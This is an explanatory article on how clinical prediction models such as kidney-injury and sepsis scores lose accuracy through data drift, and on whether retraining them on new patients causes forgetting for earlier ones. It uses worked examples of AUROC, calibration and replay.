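# Reliability of clinical prediction models that are retrained on new patients

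## What does it mean to retrain a clinical prediction model, and how is its accuracy measured?

A clinical prediction model is a formula or computer program that uses information about a patient to estimate the probability that they have an undiagnosed condition, such as cancer, or will have a future event, such as death in hospital. Older models are mostly regression equations with a few inputs, while newer ones use machine learning and may have dozens or thousands of inputs. Both kinds contain parameters, which are numbers that determine how the inputs combine into a risk. A computer sets these parameters by fitting the model to the records of past patients. Retraining means estimating them again, either from scratch or starting from their old values, on data that include newer patients.

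Hospitals and manufacturers retrain models because patients and care change, which can make a model less accurate if it is not updated. Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York updates its prostate cancer models every year, according to *Updating Clinical Risk Stratification Models Using Rank-Based Compatibility* (Ötles, Denton and Wiens, 2023). The software company Epic revised its sepsis model, which tens of thousands of American clinicians use, after reports that it performed poorly. But an update can also make a model worse for some patients whose outcomes it used to predict accurately. Whether it has done so depends on which kind of accuracy is measured and which patients are included.

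### From patient records to an alert on the ward

Acute kidney injury is a sudden loss of kidney function. *Early Warning Systems for Acute Kidney Injury Prediction Before Clinical Onset* (Bakhit, Elsheikh and colleagues, 2026) reports that the condition affects about one in five hospitalised adults worldwide. Doctors usually detect it from a rise in blood creatinine, a waste product that healthy kidneys clear, but the rise can lag 24 to 48 hours behind the fall in kidney function. ESTOP-AKI, a model from the University of Chicago, is designed to give an earlier warning, which would leave time to stop a harmful drug or correct a patient's fluids.

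The model's inputs come from the electronic health record. Churpek, Carey and colleagues (2020), in *Internal and External Validation of a Machine Learning Risk Score*, describe a version with 59 inputs, including age, vital signs, routine blood tests, nurses' assessments and recent trends such as the highest heart rate in the past 24 hours. When a measurement was missing, they used the patient's last recorded value or, if there was none, the typical value for that part of the hospital.

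Training also requires a label for each record, which is the answer the model should have given. For ESTOP-AKI, the label is whether the patient developed stage 2 kidney injury, a doubling of creatinine from its baseline, within the next 48 hours. The criteria come from Kidney Disease: Improving Global Outcomes (KDIGO), a body that publishes international guidelines. Such labels contain errors because doctors often do not know a patient's normal creatinine. In a trial of the model, Churpek, Fatima and colleagues (2026, *Early Nephrology Consultation and Acute Kidney Injury in Hospitalized Patients*) enrolled 180 people who appeared to have no kidney injury and later concluded that 22 of them had arrived with it. The definition may also change. According to KDIGO's *acute kidney injury* page, a 2026 draft guideline, the first major update since 2012, adds structural biomarkers to the criteria.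 A model retrained on labels from the new definition would predict a somewhat different event.

A flexible model can fit chance patterns in its training records as well as patterns that will recur, so developers hold some data back from training. Lee, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *Deep learning models for acute kidney injury prediction*, divided about 83,000 admissions to a Korean hospital into training, validation and test sets in the ratio 8:1:1. They used the training set to fit the parameters, the validation set to guide choices during development, such as when to stop training, and the test set only to measure accuracy. Because they split the data by admission, a person admitted twice could appear in both the training set and the test set, which can make a model seem more accurate than it would be on new patients. They considered such patients too few to matter much, but acknowledged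 that a split by patient would have been stricter.

"Validation" can also mean, more broadly, any evaluation of a finished model. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) calls validation internal when the data come from the same population as the training data, and external when they come from another place, period or setting. The Chicago team did both, testing ESTOP-AKI on 48,463 further admissions to its own hospital, then on 200,613 at Loyola University Medical Center and 246,895 at the NorthShore health system, both in Illinois.

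Software recalculates a patient's score as new results arrive, and someone must decide which score is high enough to act on. In the Chicago trial, patients who scored 0.01 or higher were eligible, and they were then randomly assigned to receive an early visit from a kidney specialist or not. *Forecasting ICU Acute Kidney Injury with Actionable Lead Time*, which presents a different model, recommends a silent trial before alerts go live, in which the model runs on current patients without notifying clinicians, followed by a pilot in a few beds or a single unit.

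### Ranking patients and estimating their risk

Discrimination is the extent to which a model gives higher risk scores to patients who go on to have the event than to those who do not. The usual measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). It is calculated by pairing each patient who had the event with each patient who did not, then finding the share of pairs in which the patient with the event has the higher score. Ötles and colleagues give an example with eleven patients, where the model orders 26 of the 30 pairs correctly, so its AUROC is 26/30, or 0.87. Random scores would give about 0.5, and perfect ordering gives 1.

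ESTOP-AKI had an AUROC of 0.86 in Chicago and at NorthShore and 0.85 at Loyola, which is unusually stable. Across the 13 kidney-injury models that Bakhit and colleagues reviewed, AUROCs ranged from 0.72 to 0.99 on the developers' own data and from 0.58 to 0.87 on external data.

An AUROC depends on the group of patients used to calculate it. In Chicago, the AUROC was 0.83 for ward patients and 0.84 for intensive care patients, both lower than the 0.86 for all patients together. The overall figure also includes pairs of patients from different parts of the hospital, which are easier to rank. A model that is accurate across a population may therefore be less accurate within a subgroup.

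Calibration is the agreement between predicted risks and observed rates. If a model gives each of 100 patients a 10% risk, about 10 of them should have the event. A model can rank patients well and still be poorly calibrated. For example, suppose two models sort the same 200 patients into the same three groups but assign different risks to those groups.

| Group | Patients | Kidney injuries | Risk from model A | Risk from model B |
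|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 100 | 2 | 2% | 4% |
| Middle | 60 | 6 | 10% | 20% |
| High | 40 | 12 | 30% | 60% |

Both models have an AUROC of 0.79 (counting each tied pair as half) because doubling every risk doesn't change how patients are ranked. But model A's risks add up to 20 expected injuries, the number that actually occurred, while model B's add up to 40. A doctor relying on model B would tell patients in the high-risk group that they were more likely than not to suffer kidney injury, when fewer than a third of them did.

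Real models can also rank patients well while misestimating their risk. *An explainable and leakage-aware machine learning model for early risk stratification* reports a thyroid cancer model with an AUROC close to 0.90 at a second hospital, where only 61 events occurred for every 100 it predicted. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* describes kidney-injury models for American veterans that kept an AUROC of roughly 0.75 from 2003 to 2012 but increasingly overestimated risk. Readers of published studies often cannot tell whether this has happened, since only two of the 13 studies in the review by Bakhit and colleagues formally assessed calibration.

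### What a threshold does to accuracy

Once a hospital sets an alert threshold, three further measures apply. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the event who trigger an alert. Specificity is the share of patients without the event who don't trigger an alert. Precision, also called positive predictive value, is the share of alerts triggered by patients with the event.

With a threshold of 15%, model A in the example flags only the high group. It produces 40 alerts, of which 12 are correct, so its precision is 30%, its sensitivity 60% and its specificity 84%. Model B also flags the middle group, which increases sensitivity to 90% but produces 100 alerts and lowers precision to 18% and specificity to 54%. Both models rank patients in the same order, so these differences come entirely from calibration.

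Something similar may explain an odd result in the Korean study. The model with the highest AUROC in the main test, 0.961, was the worst at generating alerts. In a simulation of continuous monitoring with a threshold of 0.5, it flagged more than 98% of the patients who never developed kidney injury. Depending on the hospital, staff would have had to evaluate 18 to 564 alerts to find one true case, compared with about two for a model with an AUROC of 0.924. Lee and colleagues found that the first model required a much higher threshold, and that correcting its predicted risks without retraining it greatly improved calibration. But poor calibration was only part of the problem, because versions of that model trained to predict 72 hours ahead ranked patients little better than chance in the simulation.

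Precision also depends on how common the event is. At a threshold of 0.057, ESTOP-AKI had a precision of 27.0% in Chicago and 14.7% at NorthShore, although its AUROC was 0.86 in both. Stage 2 injury occurred in 3.4% of Chicago admissions and 1.4% of NorthShore's. If the model had kept its Chicago sensitivity and specificity at NorthShore, the lower incidence alone would have reduced its precision to about 13%. A fall in precision at a new site or after a population changes is therefore weak evidence that the model has become worse at distinguishing patients who will have the event from those who won't.

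Choosing a threshold is a clinical decision about which errors are more tolerable. Lowering it from 0.057 to 0.01 in the Chicago data raises sensitivity from 87.1% to 99.1%, but it also increases flagged admissions from 5,360 to 13,756 and reduces precision to 12.0%.

None of these measures establishes that patients benefit. The trial in Chicago used one unchanged version of ESTOP-AKI from 2019 to 2024, with a pause during the pandemic. The score performed about as expected, with 16.1% of enrolled patients developing stage 2 injury or worse against a forecast of 12.0%. Yet early specialist visits did not reduce the peak rise in creatinine. One possible reason, according to Churpek and colleagues, is that the treating teams fully followed only 48% of the specialists' recommendations. The score's performance also suggests that a model can remain accurate for years without retraining, although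 180 patients at a single hospital are too few to detect a modest decline.

### Ways to change a model, and the data they need

Recalibration corrects only how a model converts its score into a risk, for example by halving every risk from model B. The usual methods keep patients in the same order of risk, so they cannot improve discrimination, as Van Calster and colleagues note. Retraining re-estimates the model's parameters, which can change that order and make discrimination better or worse. Per-patient fine-tuning continues the training on one person's labelled data to give that person separate parameters.

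Whether a model can be fine-tuned to a single patient depends on what it predicts. Death can happen only once, and severe kidney injury usually happens at most once in the period that matters. ESTOP-AKI may score a patient many times during a stay, but all those scores concern a single episode, which never occurred in more than 96% of Chicago admissions. Until the event happens, the patient's history contains no example from which a computer could estimate that patient's parameters, and once it happens, a warning is too late.

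Other models predict signals that repeat in the same person, such as glucose, brain activity or stages of sleep. A glucose sensor that takes a reading every five minutes produces 288 a day, and each new reading can be used to check the previous forecast. Blood pressure is also measured repeatedly during surgery or intensive care. Feng, Phillips and colleagues (2022), in *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement*, contrast blood pressure forecasts, which staff can soon compare with the measured value, with predictions of outcomes such as death or a second cancer, which take much longer to check. Labels can still take effort to obtain when a signal repeats. A sleep recording yields hundreds of short segments a night, and an expert or another program has to assign a sleep stage to each.

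When a model predicts a repeating signal, its accuracy can be measured for one person over time, for instance by checking how well it separates that person's low-glucose hours from the rest. An event that happens only once leaves nothing to compare within the person, so accuracy can only be measured across a group.

### Who the earlier patients are

An update can make a model worse for "earlier patients", a phrase that can refer to two groups. The first group is people whose records helped train the first version and who are still under care, such as someone who has worn the same type of glucose sensor for years. Hospitals have many such patients too, as 39.3% of patients in the Chicago trial returned to hospital within 90 days. The second group is new patients who resemble the first cohort in age, illness or treatment, but whose data the developers have never seen.

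The easiest way to check whether retraining has made a model less accurate for earlier patients is to run the updated model on the stored records of the first cohort. A drop in accuracy there matters if similar patients will arrive in the future, because the model is likely to be less accurate for them too. The drop does not harm the first cohort, because their admissions are over and no clinician will act on the new scores.

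Patients in the Chicago cohort had a mean age of 57 and half were African American, while at NorthShore the mean age was 67 and 7% were African American. Suppose a developer retrained ESTOP-AKI on NorthShore's records and it then became less accurate on the stored Chicago records. If the Chicago hospital adopted the new version, this drop would suggest that predictions for its incoming patients might also be less accurate. If only NorthShore used it, the drop would be relevant to the NorthShore patients who resemble Chicago's.

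Lower accuracy on old records can be a sign that the update worked. Feng and colleagues describe a hospital that adopts new guidelines for treating low blood pressure, which changes the relation between a patient's past medication and later blood pressure. A model that still fitted the old records perfectly would now be wrong about everyone, including returning patients. Returning patients are also older than when their records were made, and perhaps sicker. The more direct test of an update therefore uses both new measurements from people who have remained in care and recent admissions of patients who match the first cohort.

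## Why does a deployed model lose accuracy when nobody has changed it?

A model's parameters reflect the patients, treatments and record-keeping of the period its training data came from. When any of these changes, the same parameters can produce less accurate predictions. This is called drift, and statisticians describe it using three probabilities. If x is a patient's inputs, such as age and blood test results, and y is the outcome, then P(x) is how common each kind of patient is, P(y) is how common the outcome is, and P(y given x) is the risk for a patient with particular inputs. *Unsupervised Characterization of Temporal Dataset Shifts as an Early Indicator* (Fernández-Narro, Ferri and colleagues, 2025) calls a change in P(x) covariate shift, a change in P(y) prior probability shift, and a change in P(y given x) concept shift.

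The three are linked because the overall rate of an outcome, P(y), is the average of P(y given x) across the patients treated. P(y) therefore cannot change unless the mix of patients or their individual risks change.

### Changes in patients, outcome rates and risks

The coronavirus pandemic abruptly changed P(x), the distribution of a model's inputs. *Emerging algorithmic bias* (Davis, Dorn and colleagues, 2025) cites a sepsis model whose alerts rose by 43% in the first months of the pandemic, as patients' characteristics and symptoms changed. The increase led to the model's temporary shutdown.

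If a model estimates every patient's risk correctly and those risks stay the same, a change in P(x) leaves it well calibrated but can still change its AUROC. Suppose the hospital in the earlier example of 200 patients starts treating the 100 low-risk patients at home. The remaining 100 patients have 18 kidney injuries, exactly as many as model A predicts, but its AUROC falls from 0.79 to 0.66 because the pairs of patients that were easiest to rank are gone. Its risk estimate for each remaining patient is as accurate as before. In practice, no model estimates every risk correctly, and calibration gets worse if the new patients are of a kind whose risks the model estimates poorly.

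A change in P(y) has almost the opposite effect. Davis and colleagues studied operations at US veterans' hospitals, where the rate of unplanned readmission within 30 days fell from 9.3% in 2013 to 7.3% in 2023. Suppose that readmitted patients had the same mix of characteristics in both years, and that the other patients did too. Bayes' theorem then gives each patient's new risk, expressed as odds (the probability of the event divided by the probability of no event):

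new odds = old odds × (new overall odds ÷ old overall odds)

The overall odds fell from 0.103 to 0.079, so we multiply everyone's odds by 0.77. A patient whose risk was 20% in 2013 now has a risk of about 16%. Like model B in the earlier example, an unchanged model would overestimate risk for everyone but keep the same AUROC.

A change in P(y given x) can harm both calibration and discrimination. Suppose a new treatment halves deaths from heart failure but does not affect deaths from pneumonia. An older model will overestimate the risk for patients with heart failure, and it may also rank them above pneumonia patients who are now at higher risk. Lowering every patient's predicted risk by the same factor would not correct the ranking.

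Such changes don't always affect a whole model much. *Temporal Heterogeneity of Factors Associated with Intra-ICU Mortality* (2026) examined intensive care records from Silesia, Poland, between 2010 and 2020. After adjustment for other factors, 15 of 37 associations with death differed significantly between the earlier and later years. Yet a model tested on later patients ranked them by risk as well as before, and its main fault was an incorrect overall level of predicted risk. The study's explanation is that the changes partly cancelled each other out.

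Calibration usually worsens more easily than discrimination because any general rise or fall in risk disturbs it. The AUROC, which measures discrimination, falls only if patients' order of risk changes or the new mix of patients is harder to rank.

### Changes in what the record contains

A model receives only what staff and machines have recorded about a patient. *Prediction of Survival Outcomes under Clinical Presence Shift* (2025) uses the term "clinical presence shift" for a change in what information is recorded and when. Such a shift will change both the distribution of recorded inputs and their relation to the outcome, even if patients are just as ill as before.

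Even minor changes in administrative habits can reduce a model's accuracy. *From prediction to practice* (2026) describes a model that predicts which patients will miss an MRI appointment. Its most predictive input was the recorded reason for the appointment. The entry "None Given" accounted for about 13–15% of appointments from 2015 to 2019 but later fell to 5–6%. The model's AUROC fell from 0.65 in validation to 0.61 in a 13-month silent trial, and the study attributes part of the drop to shifts like this one.

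Yang, Karstens and colleagues found a much larger loss in *AI Gone Astray*, a technical supplement to an investigation by the health news site STAT. They built models that predict sepsis in intensive care six hours ahead, using MIMIC-IV, a public database of records from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. One set of inputs imitated Epic's sepsis model and included diagnoses, laboratory results and medication. Another imitated a product from the company Dascena and contained only age and six vital signs. For each set they trained a logistic regression and a recurrent neural network, which processes hourly data in sequence. They trained all the models in the table below on patients from 2008–2010.

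| Inputs and type of model | AUROC 2008–2010 | 2011–2013 | 2014–2016 | 2017–2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epic inputs, neural network | 0.729 | 0.723 | 0.578 | 0.525 |
| Epic inputs without diagnosis codes, neural network | 0.716 | 0.731 | 0.721 | 0.671 |
| Epic inputs, logistic regression | 0.706 | 0.701 | 0.679 | 0.626 |
| Epic inputs without diagnosis codes, logistic regression | 0.715 | 0.702 | 0.692 | 0.633 |
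| Vital signs and age, neural network | 0.723 | 0.726 | 0.730 | 0.707 |
| Vital signs and age, logistic regression | 0.687 | 0.696 | 0.682 | 0.640 |

The neural network with Epic's inputs performed little better than chance by the end. In October 2015 the hospital had switched from the ninth to the tenth revision of the International Classification of Diseases (ICD) diagnosis codes. The models had been trained only on the old codes, so they could not use the new ones to identify patients with conditions such as diabetes or heart failure. Removing the codes from the inputs eliminated most of the neural network's decline. But the logistic regression lost about 0.08 with or without them, so the new codes cannot be the whole explanation.

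Another possible cause is that the label changed. The definition of sepsis in the study depends partly on when doctors order antibiotics and laboratory cultures. Over the decade, staff took fewer samples in the first ten hours of a stay, and the average recorded onset of sepsis moved from 9 hours to 12. Some of the apparent change in the disease therefore came from different testing.

These results do not measure the accuracy of Epic's or Dascena's products, whose code is not public. They also depend on the assumption that a hospital would keep using a model for years after a coding change without updating it. Still, Fernández-Narro and colleagues found a similar break in MIMIC-IV with models that predict death in hospital. The models' results fell into two groups, before and after the new codes, even though the researchers had merged codes from both versions into broad categories to make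 them comparable.

### Unchanged models followed over time

The largest recent study examined the Care Assessment Needs score, which the US Veterans Health Administration (VA) calculates every week for more than five million primary care patients. The score ranks patients by their risk of being admitted to hospital or dying within 90 days. In *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025) used the model's original coefficients to calculate 27.8 million scores for the Decembers of 2016 to 2020. They found no significant drift between 2016 and 2018, but by 2020 precision among the top-scoring tenth of patients had fallen from 18.3% to 14.3%, equivalent to about 18,000 more false positives. The AUROC remained stable.

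A lower outcome rate, P(y), can explain nearly all of the decline in precision, since precision falls when an outcome becomes rarer. The share of patients who died or entered hospital fell from 3.8% to 3.0%, mostly during the pandemic. If the score had kept its 2016 sensitivity of about 48%, the lower rate alone would have reduced precision to 14.4%. Leaving out the inputs the researchers suspected of causing drift did not reduce the drift, which also fits this explanation. But the model was also miscalibrated for the patients at highest risk, and calibration for those patients matters more to clinicians than average calibration.

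The loss of precision affected a quality measure, because VA offices use the score to check whether high-risk veterans receive palliative care. Among high-scoring patients who received it, the share who neither died nor entered hospital within 90 days rose from 61% in 2018 to 69% in 2020. The measure increasingly included people who were not at the end of life or about to be admitted.

Studies of several systems in live use are rarer. In *Validation is not enough*, Kopanitsa (2026) followed four systems at one large healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months, during which their parameters and thresholds stayed the same. The study measured the calibration slope, among other things. The slope is ideally 1, and a lower value means that high predicted risks are too high and low ones too low. For a system that predicts transfer to intensive care, the AUROC fell only from 0.82 to 0.81 in the first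 six months and later to 0.78, while the slope fell from 1.01 to 0.88 and then to 0.71. A sepsis system changed in almost the same way. A system based on scans had a larger fall in AUROC, from 0.86 to 0.79, but a smaller fall in slope, from 1.03 to 0.89.

Calibration was worse in periods when more inputs were missing or late, but it had little association with changes in patient demographics. This suggests that data supply and record-keeping may matter more than who the patients are, though evidence from four unnamed systems at one organisation is not enough to establish that. Live use also makes accuracy harder to measure. If staff respond to an alert and prevent a patient's transfer to intensive care, the alert will look like a false alarm in the record, and a useful model will appear to have become less accurate.

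A model's AUROC can stay high while its predictions become less useful. Williams, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction*, trained a model on emergency department visits to a hospital in Perth, Australia, in 2016 and 2017, then ran it unchanged on 455,496 visits from 2018 to 2023. Its average AUROC was 0.875, slightly higher than the 0.860 in the original data. But adding up patients' predicted risks to forecast the number of beds needed gave an average error of 7.4 beds a day, compared with almost none in the original data. Some deterioration is normal on data that wasn't used to fit the model, but a bed manager relying on the AUROC would have missed it.

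Both kinds of accuracy declined in an unchanged model at a children's emergency department. *Optimising Retraining Frequency for a Paediatric Emergency Department Admission Prediction Model* (2026) reports that the model's AUROC fell from 0.852 in 2019 to 0.799 in 2024, while its daily bed error rose from 2.7 to 10.6. In a model of severe tooth loss based on American health surveys, the decline was almost entirely in calibration. *Algorithmovigilance in AI-Based Oral-Health Surveillance* (2026) reports that the model's AUROC fell from 0.864 in 2016 to 0.850 in 2024, but by then only 79 cases occurred for every 100 it predicted.

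Davis and colleagues found that calibration worsened in three models trained on data from veterans' operations in 2013 and followed until 2023. The models predicted death, pneumonia and readmission. Calibration worsened most for readmission, which had become less common.

British heart surgery is an exception to this pattern. In *Performance Drift in Machine Learning Models for Cardiac Surgery Risk Prediction*, Dong, Sinha and colleagues (2024) used national records of 227,087 adults who had operations between 2012 and early 2019. They trained five models on patients from 2012 to 2016 and tested them on later ones. Over the 27 months of testing, the fitted trend in AUROC fell by about 0.01 for the steadiest model and 0.04 for the least steady, a neural network. Calibration hardly changed in the four models that started out well calibrated. Some of the sharpest drops in overall performance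 coincided with abrupt changes in the proportions of planned, urgent and emergency operations. This suggests that a change in P(x), the mix of patients, contributed to the drops, although coinciding dates are weak evidence of cause.

### Models that stayed accurate

Several models have stayed accurate for years. *Machine Learning-Driven Prediction of Intensive Care Units Mortality and Length of Stay* (2026) tested models from Hong Kong's public hospitals on patients from 2018. A model trained on 2008 patients had an AUROC of 0.852, which was 0.026 lower than the 0.878 of a model trained on 2017 patients.

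In *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (2024), Cabanillas Silva, Sun and colleagues trained separate models to predict delirium, sepsis and acute kidney injury at each of two German hospitals, then tested them on patients from later years, up to 2021. None of the six models had a significant change in AUROC, even during the pandemic. The kidney injury models also stayed well calibrated. Calibration shifted for delirium and sepsis at one hospital, and slightly for sepsis at the other.

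The researchers suggest that the labels may explain the difference, though they did not test this. They identified kidney injury from laboratory values, using KDIGO's criteria, but delirium and sepsis from diagnosis codes assigned at discharge, which can change with coding policy. Laboratory results do not guarantee stability, however, since the kidney injury models for American veterans mentioned earlier increasingly overestimated risk over nine years.

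Alert workload also rose at the first German hospital while the sepsis model's AUROC stayed stable. The model flagged 11.9% of admissions in 2018 and 17.2% in 2021, although about 1.7% of patients had sepsis in both years. Even if it had caught every case, at most 14% of flagged admissions would have had sepsis in 2018 and 10% in 2021. The researchers think longer patient records were the likely cause, since each additional observation can push a score over the threshold. They still found no significant change in net benefit, a measure that weighs correct alerts against false ones, at the thresholds they considered clinically relevant. Records also grew longer at the second hospital, but alert rates stayed level.

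### Why a random test set can hide drift

Developers often test a model by pooling several years of records and randomly assigning patients to the training and test sets. The training set then includes patients from the same years as the test set, so the model can learn from the new codes and treatments that appear in the test. A hospital that adopts the model will use it on future patients, whose records could not have been in the training set. A time-ordered split, which trains on earlier patients and tests on later ones, is closer to how the hospital will use the model.

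Zhou, Chen and Lipton (2023), in *Evaluating Model Performance in Medical Datasets Over Time*, compared testing models on a random split of the records with testing them on later records. They used six sources of data, including cancer registries, COVID-19 cases and chest X-rays. To test on later records, they chose a series of past dates, trained a model on the records available at each one, and tested it on all later periods. Models tested on a random split mostly had higher AUROCs than any model developers could have built at the time. None of the 23 papers at a 2022 conference on machine learning for health accounted for time in its evaluation.

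The largest drops were in the cancer registries. In 1988 the registries introduced new fields describing how far a tumour had spread, and models that predicted five-year survival became much more accurate. When the registries dropped those fields in 2003, many models that relied on them suddenly became less accurate. AUROCs were relatively stable in three other sources, which covered deaths in intensive care, deaths among people waiting for a liver transplant, and findings on chest X-rays. The intensive care data came from MIMIC-IV, the same database in which the sepsis model collapsed, so whether a model drifts depends on its inputs and outcome as well as on the hospital. The stability may be slightly overstated, because MIMIC-IV gives each patient's admission date only as a three-year range, which can blur sudden changes.

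How the data are split can also affect which model looks best. On randomly split data, a neural network matched or beat logistic regression for all three cancers that Zhou and colleagues studied. As the models aged, the simpler logistic regression overtook the neural network, after about 4 years for lung cancer, 5 for colon cancer and 30 for breast cancer.

A time-ordered test still reveals only the effects of changes that have already happened. The sepsis model whose AUROC eventually fell to 0.525 had an AUROC of 0.723 on patients from 2011–2013, just 0.006 lower than at the start. A hospital that tested it on those patients would have had little reason to worry, even though the diagnosis codes changed two years later.

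## Does retraining on newer patients make a model worse for earlier ones?

Retraining a drifted model on recent patients can make it less accurate for patients like those in the original training data. Machine-learning researchers call this loss forgetting, or catastrophic forgetting when it is severe. In models that predict kidney injury, sepsis and other outcomes, the loss ranges from barely detectable to large. Its size depends largely on how much the newer patients differ from the earlier ones and whether developers take steps to prevent it.

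### How training on new patients displaces the old fit

Training a model means finding parameters that keep a loss function low. The loss function measures the model's error on the training records. Developers usually train neural networks by gradient descent, which repeatedly calculates how a small change in each parameter would affect the loss, then moves every parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the loss.

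If all the training records come from new patients, the loss measures error only for those patients. Retraining will then change the model in ways that improve predictions for new patients even slightly, however much those changes worsen predictions for earlier patients. According to *A Path Toward Explainable AI and Autonomous Adaptive Intelligence*, this can happen in any learning algorithm that updates shared parameters using the error on current data while ignoring past data.

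A model with a single parameter, w, shows how the loss arises. Suppose w sets how much an abnormal test result raises a patient's predicted risk. The best value is 2 for the earlier cohort and 1 for the newer one. If w* stands for a cohort's best value, its excess error (the error above the lowest the model could achieve for that cohort) is:

excess error = (w − w*)²

Training on the newer cohort starts with w at its old value of 2, and each step moves w a fifth of the remaining distance towards 1.

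| Stage of training | w | Excess error, earlier patients | Excess error, newer patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before retraining | 2.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| After 1 step on newer patients | 1.80 | 0.04 | 0.64 |
| After 3 steps | 1.51 | 0.24 | 0.26 |
| After 10 steps | 1.11 | 0.80 | 0.01 |
| Fully trained on newer patients | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Fully trained on a mix of 30% earlier and 70% newer | 1.30 | 0.49 | 0.09 |

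The first step of retraining reduces the error for newer patients by 0.36 and adds only 0.04 to the error for earlier patients. After the tenth step, further training reduces the error for newer patients by only 0.01 more and adds another 0.20 for earlier patients. A developer who stops early can therefore get much of the improvement for newer patients with a fraction of the added error for earlier ones.

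Training on a mix of both cohorts also limits the damage. With 30% earlier and 70% newer patients, the computer minimises 0.3(w − 2)² + 0.7(w − 1)², which gives the weighted average of the two best values, 0.3 × 2 + 0.7 × 1 = 1.3. Compared with training fully on newer patients alone, this lowers the excess error for earlier patients from 1.00 to 0.49 and raises it for newer patients from 0 to 0.09. If 30% of future patients resemble the earlier cohort, the average excess error falls from 0.30 to 0.21.

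No value of w suits both cohorts, so some loss of accuracy is unavoidable here, but larger models are more flexible. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, point out that many different settings of a large network's parameters perform equally well, so there is probably one that suits the new data and lies close to the old setting. Ordinary training does not favor that setting, because the training loss does not measure how well the model works for earlier patients.

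### A kidney injury model moved from veterans to Michigan

In 2019 the AI company DeepMind published a model that predicts acute kidney injury up to 48 hours ahead. It developed the model from the records of more than 700,000 US veterans, nearly all of them men, so other researchers questioned whether it would work elsewhere. Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2022) built a similar model to test this in *Generalizability of an acute kidney injury prediction model across health systems*. They had data on 278,813 stays in veterans' hospitals, where 94% of patients were male, and 165,359 stays at the University of Michigan, where half of patients were male.

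Their model consisted of decision trees. Each tree is a series of yes-or-no questions about a patient's data that ends in a number, and the model adds up the numbers from all its trees. Training adds one tree at a time and fits each to the errors left by the previous trees. Training on veterans produced 160 trees. The researchers then continued training on about 33,000 Michigan stays, adding only ten more trees before further ones brought almost no improvement there.

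The update left the original 160 trees unchanged and added ten new ones, which were fitted only to correct errors in Michigan. Because the new trees contribute to every patient's score, an update like this can make a model worse for earlier patients even though it changes none of the existing parameters.

In Michigan, the update raised the AUROC for stage 2 injury or worse from 0.655 to 0.818 and improved calibration. The AUROC fell only for injuries that required dialysis, from 0.956 to 0.935. The table gives the results for stage 3 injury or worse, where the difference between men and women in Michigan had been largest.

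| Test patients | AUROC, original model | AUROC, extended model |
|---|---|---|
| Michigan, all | 0.798 | 0.872 |
| Michigan, women | 0.763 | 0.855 |
| Michigan, men | 0.827 | 0.886 |
| Veterans, all | 0.834 | 0.823 |
| Veterans, women | 0.711 | 0.691 |
| Veterans, men | 0.839 | 0.828 |

The extended model was slightly less accurate for veterans overall. Its AUROC fell by 0.011 at stage 3 and by 0.002 to 0.015 at the other three levels of severity. This is forgetting in the ordinary sense, and it affected both men and women.

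The gap between male and female veterans also widened, from about 0.13 to 0.14, because the model lost more accuracy for women than for men. But a gap can narrow without the model improving for anyone. For injuries that required dialysis, the gap narrowed from 0.061 to 0.046 only because the AUROC for men fell from 0.954 to 0.939 while the AUROC for women stayed at 0.893.

The evidence for the wider gap is weak. The model makes a prediction every six hours, and in the veterans' test data only 88 of 41,443 predictions for women preceded a stage 3 injury. The 95% confidence interval for women's AUROC ran from 0.652 to 0.770 before the update and from 0.632 to 0.750 after it. A change of 0.01 in the gap could easily be due to chance. The overall decline is small but more credible, because it is based on 1,775 predictions that preceded a stage 3 injury and appears at every level of severity.

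The update did not help female veterans. If the original model was inaccurate for women only because it had seen too few of them, training on more than 16,000 stays by Michigan women should have helped women in both places. To check whether Michigan's women were simply a different kind of patient, Cao and colleagues reweighted the Michigan test data so that its women resembled female veterans in average age, race, chronic kidney disease and heart failure. The extended model remained about as accurate for this group as for Michigan patients generally. In the University of Michigan's *An AI model predicting acute kidney injury works*, Cao concludes that patient characteristics cannot be the whole explanation. The team suspects differences in how veterans' hospitals treat women, though the small number of injuries could also have distorted the results.

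These losses would affect veterans only if their own hospitals adopted the extended model.

### Training on one hospital after another

A company that sells a model to a growing list of hospitals might update it at each one. Amrollahi, Shashikumar and colleagues (2022) simulated this in *Leveraging clinical data across healthcare institutions for continual learning*, using a neural network that predicts sepsis four hours ahead. They trained it on intensive care patients at UC San Diego, then at Emory University Hospital and Grady Hospital in Atlanta, and finally at Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston. The four cohorts had about 104,000 patients in total. After each round, they tested the model on held-out patients from all four.

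Plain fine-tuning, which continues training on each new hospital's data without any safeguard for earlier performance, made the model less accurate at the hospitals where it had been trained before. Its AUROC at Emory fell from 0.93 immediately after training there to 0.90 after training at the next two hospitals. In San Diego, precision at a fixed alert threshold fell from 37.3% to 31.3%, so staff would have had to evaluate about 3.2 alerts to find one true case, up from 2.7.

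The San Diego test patients were the same throughout, so a change in how common sepsis was cannot explain the fall in precision. A general shift in predicted risk cannot explain it either, because that would normally move precision and sensitivity in opposite directions, and sensitivity also fell below its original 80%. The model must therefore have become worse at ranking patients by risk.

*ConSurv* (2025) also describes severe forgetting in cancer survival models that combine several kinds of patient data, when they are fine-tuned on one dataset after another. But a model without further training was much less accurate on new datasets than one trained on them.

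### Replaying old records

The most direct remedy is replay, which means keeping some earlier records and mixing them into later training. The loss then includes error on earlier patients, which discourages changes that make predictions worse for them. Kirkpatrick and colleagues note that forgetting does not occur when a network trains on interleaved data from every task, because training can optimise the parameters for all the tasks together.

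Developers must decide how much weight the old records receive. King, Krueger and colleagues (2026), in *A Domain Incremental Continual Learning Benchmark for ICU Time Series Model Transportability*, give the standard formula, in which s is the number of hospitals so far:

loss = (1/s) × error on new records + (1 − 1/s) × error on replayed records

With two hospitals, each gets half the weight. In the one-parameter example, that would give w = 1.5 and an excess error of 0.25 for each cohort. When a tenth hospital joins, its patients would get only a tenth of the weight.

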